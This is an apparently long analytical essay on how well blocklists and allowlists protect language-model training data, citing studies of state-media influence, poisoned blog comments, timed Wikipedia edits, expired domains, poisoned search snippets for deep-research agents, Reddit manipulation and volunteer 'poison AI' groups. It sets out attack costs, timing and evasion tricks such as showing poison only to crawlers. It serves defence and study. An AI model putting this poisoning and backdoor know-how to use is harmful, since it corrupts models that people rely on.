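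In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset of web text. They counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with the collected articles that human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from about 3% to 24%.

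Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest, about 2.7 million, were on other sites. Even a complete list of official and news sites would therefore cover at most 12% of this material. A developer could add sites that copy official text in bulk, but would first have to find them.

Precision would also be poor. Waight and colleagues counted the documents from China's government domain, gov.cn, and its court website, which together made up 1.65% of the Chinese text, again about 3.1 million documents. At most 12% of these could have matched the scripted articles, because only about 370,000 matching documents came from government and news sites combined. The rest may still contain propaganda, since the two collections cover only part of what the state writes. But government websites also carry court notices, regulations and weather warnings, which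 are of some use to a model that answers questions in Chinese.

Excluding this text is justified only if it does enough harm to outweigh the loss. To measure its effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then asked it questions about China in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made its answers more favorable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

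That experiment concentrated the articles late in training, so the 6,400 figure is a poor guide to how many it would take to shift a model when they are scattered among trillions of tokens. For commercial models the evidence is indirect. Nine research assistants compared answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, models' answers in the local language were also more favorable to the government where the press was less free. Other differences between languages might explain part of this, but the training experiment makes it hard to believe that state media have no influence.

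### State media in small languages

Excluding state media outlets loses little text in large languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched the websites of state outlets against FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, labels each outlet as controlled or independent based on State Media Monitor, a database that assesses funding, ownership and editorial control. In English, state media of both kinds made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl.

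Shares in other languages vary greatly. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and is the fraction of a language's pages that a developer would lose by excluding every outlet labeled "controlled".

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media | Of these, controlled | Lost by excluding controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Mandarin) | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |
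| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Turkish | 95.1 million | 3.4% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

State media supply about 30,000 of the 166,000 Uyghur pages, or 17.8%. Some single websites have more pages in English than the whole Uyghur collection. The outlets behind 41.5% of the state media pages have no label, so whoever compiled the exclusion list would have to decide about them separately. Excluding state media could hurt a model more than the share of pages suggests because, as Li and colleagues note, web text in languages like Uyghur is often poor, and professionally edited news may be among the best of it. They did not train models with and without these outlets, so their figures don't show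 how much ability a model would lose.

The definition of the list matters as much as its accuracy. The state outlets in Māori, Scottish Gaelic and Norwegian Nynorsk are independent public broadcasters. A list of "state media" would remove 6% to 8% of the text in each language, but a list of "controlled" media would remove none.

The labels a developer relies on can also change. In 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, so the change moved about 9.2 million of the 15.7 million English pages from American state media (58.3%) into the controlled category. The agency published many of those pages long before the change.

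Even an accurate label for a source is little help in judging a given page. The sample articles that Li and colleagues print include a Qatari newspaper's report on an English football cup and a South African site's item about a new album by the singer Davido. Both countries' outlets are labeled controlled throughout. Excluding them would remove this sports and music coverage along with anything their governments wanted to promote.

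Losing this text would probably do the most harm in the languages where it has the most influence. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence on a model to be strongest in a language that has little training text and is spoken mainly in one country. The model then has little else to learn from about that country's politics.

Li and colleagues tested something similar, but with models that looked up documents when answering instead of training on them. They asked four models, in several languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. A model's answers varied more between languages when it was given only outlets from the country associated with the question's language than when it was given outlets from all the claimants. But using all the claimants' outlets also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, so mixing rival propaganda does not reliably solve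 the problem.

A developer might as well exclude the controlled outlets for Russian or Chinese, since this removes about 1% of the text or less, even if most copies of the propaganda survive elsewhere. For Uyghur, it removes a tenth of the text, which is difficult to justify unless the developer has checked what the outlets publish. Dropping only their political articles would do less damage, but it requires reading the documents.

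### A lost email and a lost page

When a mail filter silently discards a legitimate message, such as a job offer, no other message can replace it, and the sender and recipient may never find out. A model, by contrast, rarely needs a particular page. If blog.example.org/pruning is missing from its training data, a hundred other pages explain how to prune apple trees.

Developers can discard much of their text with the usual filters and still have enough to train on. Penedo and colleagues removed nearly 90% of the documents they started with and had about five trillion tokens left. By comparison, losing the 0.73% of pages that matched the uncorrected UT1 list hardly matters.

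Many of the copies on the web are the same page saved from the same site at different times, and an exclusion list removes all of them at once. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest version of each URL, their English collection shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million. An excluded page is therefore less likely to survive elsewhere than the amount of copying on the web suggests.

A simple calculation shows how much the value of a lost document should affect the decision. Let v be the value of a good document and h the harm done by a bad one. Excluding a source whose bad share is b is worthwhile if the harm avoided exceeds the value lost, b × h > (1 − b) × v, which means that

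b > v / (v + h).

A mail administrator who considers losing a legitimate message ten times as bad as receiving a spam message should block only senders whose mail is more than 91% spam. If a developer thinks a poisoned page does a hundred times as much harm as a good page does good, they should exclude any source that is more than about 1% poisoned. In a small language, a good page might be worth ten times as much, which would raise the threshold to about 9%.

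These ratios are invented, but the formula can also show what ratio a real rule implies. The 0.1% threshold that Okazaki and colleagues set for names of dating sites makes sense if a page containing such a name does about 1,000 times as much harm as a good page does good. It also makes sense if a few such pages are a sign that the rest of the site is bad, which is probably closer to the team's reasoning.

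The formula's main weakness is that it treats every document as worth the same. With a simple backdoor, the harm may jump once a few hundred poisoned documents get through. Good pages also differ in value. A model learns far more from the first ten pages on a rare disease or a local dialect than from the next ten thousand on celebrity news. If only one site covers a subject, excluding it removes the subject but barely changes the total number of tokens. People who write about minority topics often gather on a few sites, so wrongly excluding one site can remove their subject more easily than a popular one like football.

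A developer can guard against some of this by ranking the list's entries by their share of each language's pages when reviewing them. Penedo and colleagues inspected entries with more than 4,000 matches, which was reasonable for an English dataset. A Uyghur site with 3,000 pages would fall below that threshold, although it would hold 1.8% of all the Uyghur text in FineWeb-2. Ranking by share would put it near the top.

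## Evasion: new domains and other people's websites

Even an accurate blocklist protects a model only while attackers stay on the listed sites. The argument for source exclusion assumes that moving is difficult, but attackers can register a new domain or put their text on a reputable site, for instance in a blog's comment section. A new domain has no reputation, so a developer can respond by distrusting unknown sites, though this doesn't stop text on a site the developer already trusts.

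### The price of a new name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked what happens to cooperation when people can change their names for free. One of their examples is a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders and invented stories about herself to gain sympathy. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another.

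Their model is a game that many players repeat over many rounds. Each round pairs the players at random, and each player chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points. After each round, a fixed share α of the players leaves, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what was done under a name in the past, but nobody can see who is using it.

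If players cannot change names, a simple rule keeps them cooperating. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with players who followed the rule in the last round, and cheats those who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains one point now but loses more in the next round.

This rule fails if players can change their names for free, because a player can cheat, drop the name and come back as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats. In theory that keeps everyone honest, but one malicious player or one mistake ends cooperation for all of them, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

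The remaining option is to make new names unattractive. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this paying your dues. If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), established players in a large population have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A player who cheats and returns under a new name then loses as much in dues as they gained by cheating.

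Honest newcomers pay the same dues, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. This lowers the average payoff per round from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α),

or about 0.95 in the example. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Whatever the rules, established players must do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating and coming back. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for established players to cheat newcomers, since part of what the newcomers lose goes to somebody else.

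A blocklist admits every site without a bad record, including sites with no record, so an attacker can evade it by moving to a new domain. An allowlist, or a rule against very young domains, makes new sites earn trust or wait before they are included, which also burdens people who have just started an honest website.

The web is also harder to defend than Friedman and Resnick's game. Dues work on players who expect to stay and want others to cooperate with them later. A poisoner may need to get into only one training set, so the developer has to apply the distrust before admitting any text. Friedman and Resnick allow for a few malicious players whom incentives don't deter, but they measure success by the average payoff, which a few such players hardly change. That average is a poor measure for a developer who can tolerate only a hundred poisoned documents in a corpus of billions.

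Another option is to charge for each name, as domain registration already does, usually at around ten dollars a year. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players can keep poor ones out. Similarly, a fee that would stop a state propaganda agency would drive away a hobbyist who writes about apple trees. Friedman and Resnick would prefer names that each person can get only once in a given community, from an intermediary who checks each person's identity but never learns which name they use. Domain registration, however, lets anyone hold as many domains as they can pay for.

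Research on email and web security gives some idea of how widely attackers spread their activity. The ten busiest spammers that Sinha and colleagues recorded together sent only a small share of the spam. The security vendor that Liu and colleagues studied flags almost 12 times as many new domains every day as UT1's whole phishing category contained in October 2024. Some of those are false alarms, and neither study shows how many domain names a single attacker used, but no one could keep a list of such domains up to date by hand.

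A spammer with a new domain can send mail directly to chosen recipients, but a crawler has to find a poisoner's pages by following links, and a site that nobody links to may never appear in a snapshot. Switching to a new domain is therefore probably harder for a poisoner than for a spammer, though it is unclear how much harder.

Some publishers also have good reason to keep their domain names, because a site that depends on its readers loses many of them when it changes domains. This may be why the unreliable sites in the CRED-1 dataset tend to be old. Exclusion lists should therefore work better against propaganda outlets with an audience than against sites that exist only for crawlers.

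### Poison in the comments

An attacker can avoid all of these costs by posting on someone else's website. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for comment systems. In their simulation of poisoned comments, they then put the chance of success on a random crawled page at about 0.13% per attempt.

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a simple backdoor. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts would end at once, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments. Given the survival rates for text extraction and filtering, the attacker would have to post 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments.

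In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comment systems accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to try about 820,000 of them, assuming that they pass the filters as often as other pages do. Graf and colleagues consider 100,000 to a million attempts feasible with automated posting.

The URL blocklists in the pipeline had little chance of stopping this. Suppose the 250 surviving comments are on 250 different blogs with 1,000 pages each. To remove them, the developer would have to block all 250 blogs and lose 249,750 clean pages. A developer who excludes any source that is more than 1% poisoned would keep all of them, because each is only 0.1% poisoned. In the recall formula r = c × p, c (the share of poison in nameable sources) is close to zero, so recall is too, however good the list is.

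A developer could drop every page that has comments, which would remove 3.4% of the crawl, or treat comments separately from the main text, as Graf and colleagues suggest. Either way, the developer has to inspect the page's content, because its address does not show whether it has comments.

The estimate of 190,000 pages is uncertain because the threshold and the survival rate come from different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues used long, partly random documents. The comments in the simulation were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. 250 such comments contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the backdoor experiment. Neither study tested whether so little text can plant a backdoor, and a comment long enough to hold hundreds of random tokens would probably fail the filters more often.

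Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, so no real website's spam filter or moderator had a chance to intervene. They acknowledge that the share of pages open to attackers may be lower than 3.4%. They also used only the Olmo 3 filters, and another developer's might let more or less through. Rewording the comments did not significantly improve their chance of passing the filters, as one would expect if filtering depends mostly on the host page.

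Not all third-party content reaches the training set. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When the team used a crawler that ran the code, most advertisements loaded in separate frames, so their text did not become part of the page. The few slots with text in the page contained nothing an advertiser had written.

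### What the comments do to a model

The table gives fuller results for the models that Graf and colleagues taught to prefer one company to a rival. Each figure is how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model favored the attacker's choice than a clean model of the same size did.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.1% poison, before instruction tuning | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after |
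|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Before instruction tuning, the higher dose has about the same effect at every model size. The lower dose has a larger effect on larger models. This is expected if the absolute amount of poison matters, because the smallest model saw about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest saw about 520,000.

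At the higher dose, the smallest model keeps about 40% of the shift after tuning and the largest about 14%. In the two largest models, raising the dose a hundredfold makes almost no difference after tuning. The table covers poison written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the team removed the speaker labels, the 0.1% dose still moved the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning, but no measurable shift remained afterwards.

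This is a small effect for the effort required. The 520,000 tokens that the largest model was trained on at the lower dose correspond to about 10,000 comments. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the training set and shift the tuned model's preference by 2.3 points. Commercial models are far larger than the five tested. If they also lose most of the effect in tuning, comments may be a weak way to change the claims in their output, but results from five small models are limited evidence.

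Larger models may be more susceptible to backdoors. Hu and colleagues found this in command-line agents when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, according to *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The report adds that the researchers hid the poison in documents that looked like ordinary commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. These messages are common on code-hosting platforms, which a developer can hardly exclude if they want a model to write software.

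### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

A comment on a neglected blog may stay up for years, but Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, which is one reason developers trust the site. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that quick repairs do not necessarily protect a training set. It also describes how attackers can buy expired domains that are still trusted as sources for a dataset.

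Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes full copies for download. When Carlini and colleagues did their research, the English edition made a copy on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is live when the copying process reaches its article, it stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later. The process took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so the team could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

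Carlini and colleagues then measured how long editors took to undo edits between January 2021 and June 2022. About 32% of the reversals took more than an hour. From these delays and the errors in their own predictions, they conservatively estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would have ended up in the snapshot. They did the same calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more exposed than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied.

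The team made no edits, so these are estimates of what an attacker could have done. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 edits in roughly a day to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses, which would probably stop a campaign of that size, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker targeting only a few articles could try repeatedly and would be harder to stop.

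Researchers at Wikimedia, the organization that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could delay each snapshot by a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, editors made about 50% of reversals within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth.

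Source exclusion doesn't help here, because almost any allowlist would have Wikipedia near the top. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. An allowlist would include the site because of a reputation earned over years and millions of articles, but the attacker needs to control only one article for about an hour.

### Blocking the sites that anyone can write on

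A developer could also exclude the big platforms where anyone can post. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on AI systems that run many web searches to answer a question and then write a report with citations. These agents read the pages while answering a question, not during training, but a developer choosing training data faces a similar choice between safety and lost material.

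The team asked three open systems 176 questions. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from eight platforms: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. The same few pages often came up for many questions on a topic. In a simulation, the team added about 13 words promoting a fictitious entity, such as a restaurant, to the search-result snippet for one such page. When a system retrieved the altered snippet, its report mentioned the entity 38% to 51% of the time.

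Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then blocked all eight platforms in one system, Co-STORM. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Another language model scored the reports' quality from 1 to 5, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26. This loss is very small, although the paper's abstract describes blocking as something that "degrades the quality of generated reports". The researchers caution that the score mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and could miss the loss of first-hand experience that people share on forums. They also point out that a fixed list of eight domains misses other sites that anyone can write on and sites that attackers have hacked.

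Commercial systems differ greatly in how often they cite these platforms, which accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers could not tell why.

Blocking the same eight platforms would do less to protect pretraining, because most of the comments Graf and colleagues had in mind are scattered across ordinary websites. It might also do more harm, because models learn from forums how people talk, argue and repair appliances, and searching the web when answering would not make up for that loss.

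Companies already use these platforms to influence AI systems. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that sellers of peptides, which some people take as supplements, spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers so that chatbots would pick up their claims. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that the forum banned discussion of peptides, and questions whether volunteer moderators can protect their communities for long. The ban is a kind of exclusion list by topic, so it silences honest users along with the sellers.

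### Volunteers who poison on purpose

Some people want to damage AI models in general and have nothing to sell. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them bad data. One project, Poison Fountain, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted material. Soon after the project launched in January 2026, Futurism reported that the project's members work for major US AI companies, citing a source who had spoken to The Register, a technology news site.

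The Reddit forum r/poisonai also started that January and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post absurd news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. In June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, displayed the false claim that Trump had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*.

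The false answer almost certainly came from web search and not from training, because it appeared within weeks of the supposed death and cited web pages as its sources. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a similar case, in which a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a false article on a personal website about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is too fast for a developer to have trained a model on the article and released it, so the chatbots must have found the article by searching the web, even though Schneier's title refers to training data.

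It is unknown whether r/poisonai or Poison Fountain has changed any model through its training data. 46,000 people could easily write 250 posts, but a backdoor needs many documents that pair the same trigger with the same behavior, and belief manipulation needs many that push the same claim. The forum's jokes are about unrelated subjects. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes another, in which US food regulators rule that vanilla soy lattes are legally "three bean soup". Such posts are probably closer to junk than to a planned attack, and a few thousand of them would be a tiny share of a large corpus.

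Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the forum is "clearly satire". It also said that recent improvements to its spam detection had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. A developer who disagrees about r/poisonai can exclude it with a single blocklist entry for its URL path, since the forum's name makes its purpose clear. That entry would not have prevented the rabies answer because, according to the AI Incident Database, Search Assist cited another website, WKNA49, which had published the story as news.

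## Staleness: lists that lag behind the web and outlive their facts

Source exclusion also depends on a source's past being a good guide to its future. For long-running unreliable sites, such as many of those in the CRED-1 dataset, it probably is. But other sites get hacked, change hands or disappear, and the people who compile blocklists take time to notice. A list can be out of date in three ways:

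- Late listing: the list does not yet include a source that has already turned bad.
- Outdated entries: the list still includes a source after the abuse has stopped.
- Abandonment: the operator has stopped maintaining the list, but people still use it.

Most measurements of staleness come from blocklists for phishing, malware and spam. These results don't apply directly to pretraining, because a mail server checks a message within seconds of its arrival, while a developer filters saved pages that may be months or years old.

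### How long bad sites stay off the lists

Phishing blocklists need quick updates because most phishing sites are short-lived. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng, Wardman and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing pages that were less than 30 minutes old. Most of the blocklists caught fewer than 20% of the pages at first. Twelve hours later they caught 47% to 83%, but 63% of the phishing campaigns had lasted less than two hours. Two toolbars that also looked for suspicious features caught significantly more pages at first, but the pages they recognized still took a long time to reach the blocklists.

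Browser blocklists were faster a decade later. For *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) set up 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing sites over nine months and reported them to the blocklists behind the major browsers. Simple sites were listed in as little as 55 minutes on average. Sites that used tricks common among real phishers took up to 2 hours and 58 minutes on average and were up to 19% less likely to be listed at all. Some tricks that ran JavaScript code in the visitor's browser kept sites off the blocklists entirely.

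Phishing sites commonly use cloaking, which means showing the phishing page to people and a harmless page to the blocklist's crawler. A poisoner could do the reverse and show the poison only to crawlers that collect training data. Anyone who visited the site to check a complaint would find nothing wrong, but the developer's crawl would still contain the poisoned version.

Malware lists were much slower. In *Paint it Black*, Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014) followed 15 public lists for up to two years and ran more than 300,000 malware samples, recording the domains they contacted. Of the domains that later appeared on UrlBlacklist, 53.5% were added more than a month after the researchers had first seen them in use. The specialized lists of the group Abuse.ch did better, adding 80.2% of their domains within a week.

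Many domains never appeared on any public list. For eight of the 13 malware families in the study, the 15 public lists combined included fewer than 20% of the domains. Four lists from antivirus companies together included at least 70% of the domains for every family, so the public lists' poor coverage was partly due to a lack of effort and money.

According to old records of internet lookups, about 59% of the domains on the Abuse.ch lists had been in use before they were listed, for 334 days on average. Kührer and colleagues think these domains more likely started out harmless and turned malicious later than were malicious all along. If so, relying on reputation is risky, because a domain can be harmless for nearly a year and then turn malicious.

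Combining lists helps because compilers tend to find different things. Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 lists of malicious internet addresses between December 2017 and July 2018 in *Reading the Tea Leaves*. In four of the six categories, including malware and spam, over 97% of the addresses were on only one list. But even combined lists can miss almost everything. To check the lists of computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, they used a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses, where almost any visitor is a scanner. Those lists combined included less than 2% of the 20.7 million scanners recorded there in three months.

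Paid lists can also be slow. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) compared two commercial vendors and found that the few entries they shared appeared on the slower vendor's list a month later on average.

A month's delay in listing a site matters much less when filtering training data than when filtering email. Suppose attackers plant 1,000 poisoned documents, 95% of them on sites that a list could name, and the list's compilers find those sites as quickly as the best phishing list did in 2009. If the developer filters immediately, when the list includes 20% of the sites, 810 of the documents get through. If the developer waits 12 hours and the list by then includes 83%, about 210 get through. In practice a developer may filter a crawl many months after it was made, by which time even a slow list will have added most of the sites it ever will.

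This assumes that somebody is looking for the sites. Phishing victims complain, and banks and payment companies report sites on their behalf. In the PhishTime experiment, the researchers reported the sites themselves, so the 55 minutes do not include the time it takes to discover a site. A poisoned page has no such victims until a model has trained on it, and by then adding the page to the list can protect only models trained later.

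### Entries that nobody removes

Kührer and colleagues found that many domains on the malware lists were dead, meaning that they no longer existed, showed only advertisements, or belonged to security organizations that had taken them over. UrlBlacklist, which like UT1 sorted websites into categories, had 127,745 domains in its malware section, and about 77% of them were dead. Its operators had removed 281 domains in 824 days. Shallalist, another category list, had 20,677 domains, of which more than 57% were dead, and its operators had removed 48 in 320 days.

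Regular removals did not clear every stale entry from blocklists. Abuse.ch's list for the ZeuS banking malware had dropped 8,042 domains in 832 days, but 52% of the 759 that remained were unregistered.

List operators also disagree about how long an entry should last. Li, Dunn and colleagues found one list of addresses that dropped each entry after 90 days unless there was new malicious activity from the address, and another with a 30-day limit. Over 99% of entries on a list of servers controlling the Feodo malware lasted the whole study, which ran for nearly eight months, while over 70% of entries on a similar list for ZeuS lasted less than six days.

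The right expiry period depends on the kind of abuse. When the researchers compared the lists with versions from 2016, three malware lists still shared more than 40% of their entries with the old ones, while six of the seven lists of botnet computers (ordinary machines that criminals had taken over) shared none. Propaganda outlets with an audience are probably more like the malware servers, since their owners want to keep them running, whereas a hacked blog is more like the botnet computers.

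In a mail or web filter, an entry for a dead domain does little harm until somebody else registers the domain, but it takes up space, so a careful operator will delete it. For pretraining, deleting it can be a mistake. A spam site that ran from 2016 to 2018 is still in the crawl snapshots from those years, and if the developer filters them with the cleaned list, the site's pages go into the training set. A developer who filters old crawls therefore needs the list's history as well as its latest version.

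### Lists that nobody maintains

An abandoned blocklist can start blocking everything. This happened to SpamCannibal, a DNS-based mail blocklist (DNSBL) whose operator quietly gave it up. Word to the Wise's *SpamCannibal is dead* (2018) explains that its domain registration eventually expired and speculators picked up the name. They added a wildcard DNS entry that sent visitors to any name under the domain to their own page. Most mail servers treat any answer from a DNSBL as "listed", so the wildcard entry effectively listed every address on the internet.

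The same thing happened to a list called Webiron two years later. Spam Resource's *Dead DNSBLs* (2020) calls this the usual result when a blocklist dies, because registrars and speculators commonly set up wildcards. The blackholes.us list failed differently. After it closed, its old servers' internet addresses went to a new company, which then received a constant stream of lookups from mail servers. Goldsmith's *Check your email servers* (2009) reported that the company had apparently set up a server that answered "listed" to every lookup.

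Even a list in active use can lapse. The domain of SpamCop, one of the four blocklists that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2008, expired in January 2021. According to TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder*, thousands of organizations and mail administrators found that other servers were rejecting their messages. HetrixTools (2021), a service that tells customers when their addresses appear on blocklists, stopped checking SpamCop on January 31 and resumed the next day, after SpamCop's owner had renewed the domain.

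Users often fail to notice that a list is no longer maintained. John Levine, who also wrote the standard description of DNSBLs, explained why in the blog post *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015). Administrators choose a few lists that their friends use, add them to the settings and forget about them. Announcing a list's closure has little effect, as does answering "not listed" to every lookup for a long period. The operators of AHBL, a popular list that had closed in 2014, became so exasperated that they answered "listed" to every lookup, but Levine doubted that this helped much. Levine (2021) told a mailing list for network operators that his own small list was still receiving over 100 lookups a second, although he had not updated it for more than a decade.

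When a blocklist fails by starting to list every address, a spam filter can hide the failure if it uses the list only to add points to a message's spam score. Word to the Wise's *list the world* (2018) points out that a badly run list usually adds very few points. When it starts listing every address, all messages gain the same few points and nobody notices.

Levine proposes testing each list automatically every week. By convention, every DNSBL of addresses lists 127.0.0.2 and does not list 127.0.0.1. If a list includes both or neither, it no longer works and the mail server should stop using it. For lists of domains, the equivalent test names are TEST and INVALID.

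A developer who loads a blocklist from a file is unlikely to have a failure like SpamCop's, and would notice at once if a filter removed the whole corpus. The greater risk is that the file will still work but no longer be updated. Shallalist went offline for good in January 2022. More than a year later, Chris W reported in *Shalla block list is offline but still available in pfBlocker* that users of the firewall software pfSense could still select it from a menu. The firewall displayed an error when the download failed, but a training pipeline with its own copy of the file would have kept filtering without any warning.

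Copying lists from one dataset to the next has a similar effect. The Olmo 3 developers reused the list from RefinedWeb, a dataset released in 2023, on snapshots that run to late 2024. Unless they updated it, the list cannot include any site that started after RefinedWeb's developers finished it. Levine's test would not reveal this, because old entries in the file would still match, so the developer has to check the date of the newest entry.

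### A domain with two owners

Olmo 3's 104 snapshots cover more than 11 years. A single domain may have several unrelated owners in that time, so each entry on a list needs a start date and, where appropriate, an end date.

Suppose valleyherald.example belonged to an honest local newspaper in 2015. The paper closed, its domain registration lapsed in March 2021, and a propagandist bought the name that September. The developer's snapshots contain 6,000 pages from the newspaper and 3,000 from the propagandist. Whoever compiles the blocklist notices the change in March 2023, by which time the crawler has already saved 1,200 pages of propaganda. The result depends on how the developer treats the domain:

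| Treatment of the domain | Newspaper pages kept | Propaganda pages admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No entry, because of its good record in 2015 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Entry without dates | 0 | 0 |
| Entry starting in March 2023, when the compiler noticed | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Entry starting in September 2021, when the domain changed hands | 6,000 | 0 |

Each entry's start date should be the date the source became untrustworthy, which can be long before anybody added it to the list. If a domain became untrustworthy in 2021 and a charity buys it in 2026, the entry should get an end date too, but it should stay on the list because the pages from 2021 to 2026 will still be in the archive.

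Registration records can help to date a domain's change of owner, but a lapse in registration is weak evidence on its own that the owner changed. Carlini and colleagues found two domains in one image dataset that seemed to have new owners, but the old owners had let their registrations lapse temporarily.

The saved pages may be better evidence. Between owners, a domain often shows a page of advertisements with little text. Kührer and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize such pages from features like the share of readable text and the length of the links, and it classified 99.6% of 8,000 test domains correctly. Some of these features require a live website, but a developer could check saved pages for the others. If the date the domain changed owners remains uncertain, the developer can exclude everything between the last known good page and the first known bad one, which often removes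 only advertisements.

The relevant date is when the crawler saved the page. A propagandist can date a new article "June 2016", or republish the newspaper's old stories to look respectable, but can't add a page to a snapshot that already exists.

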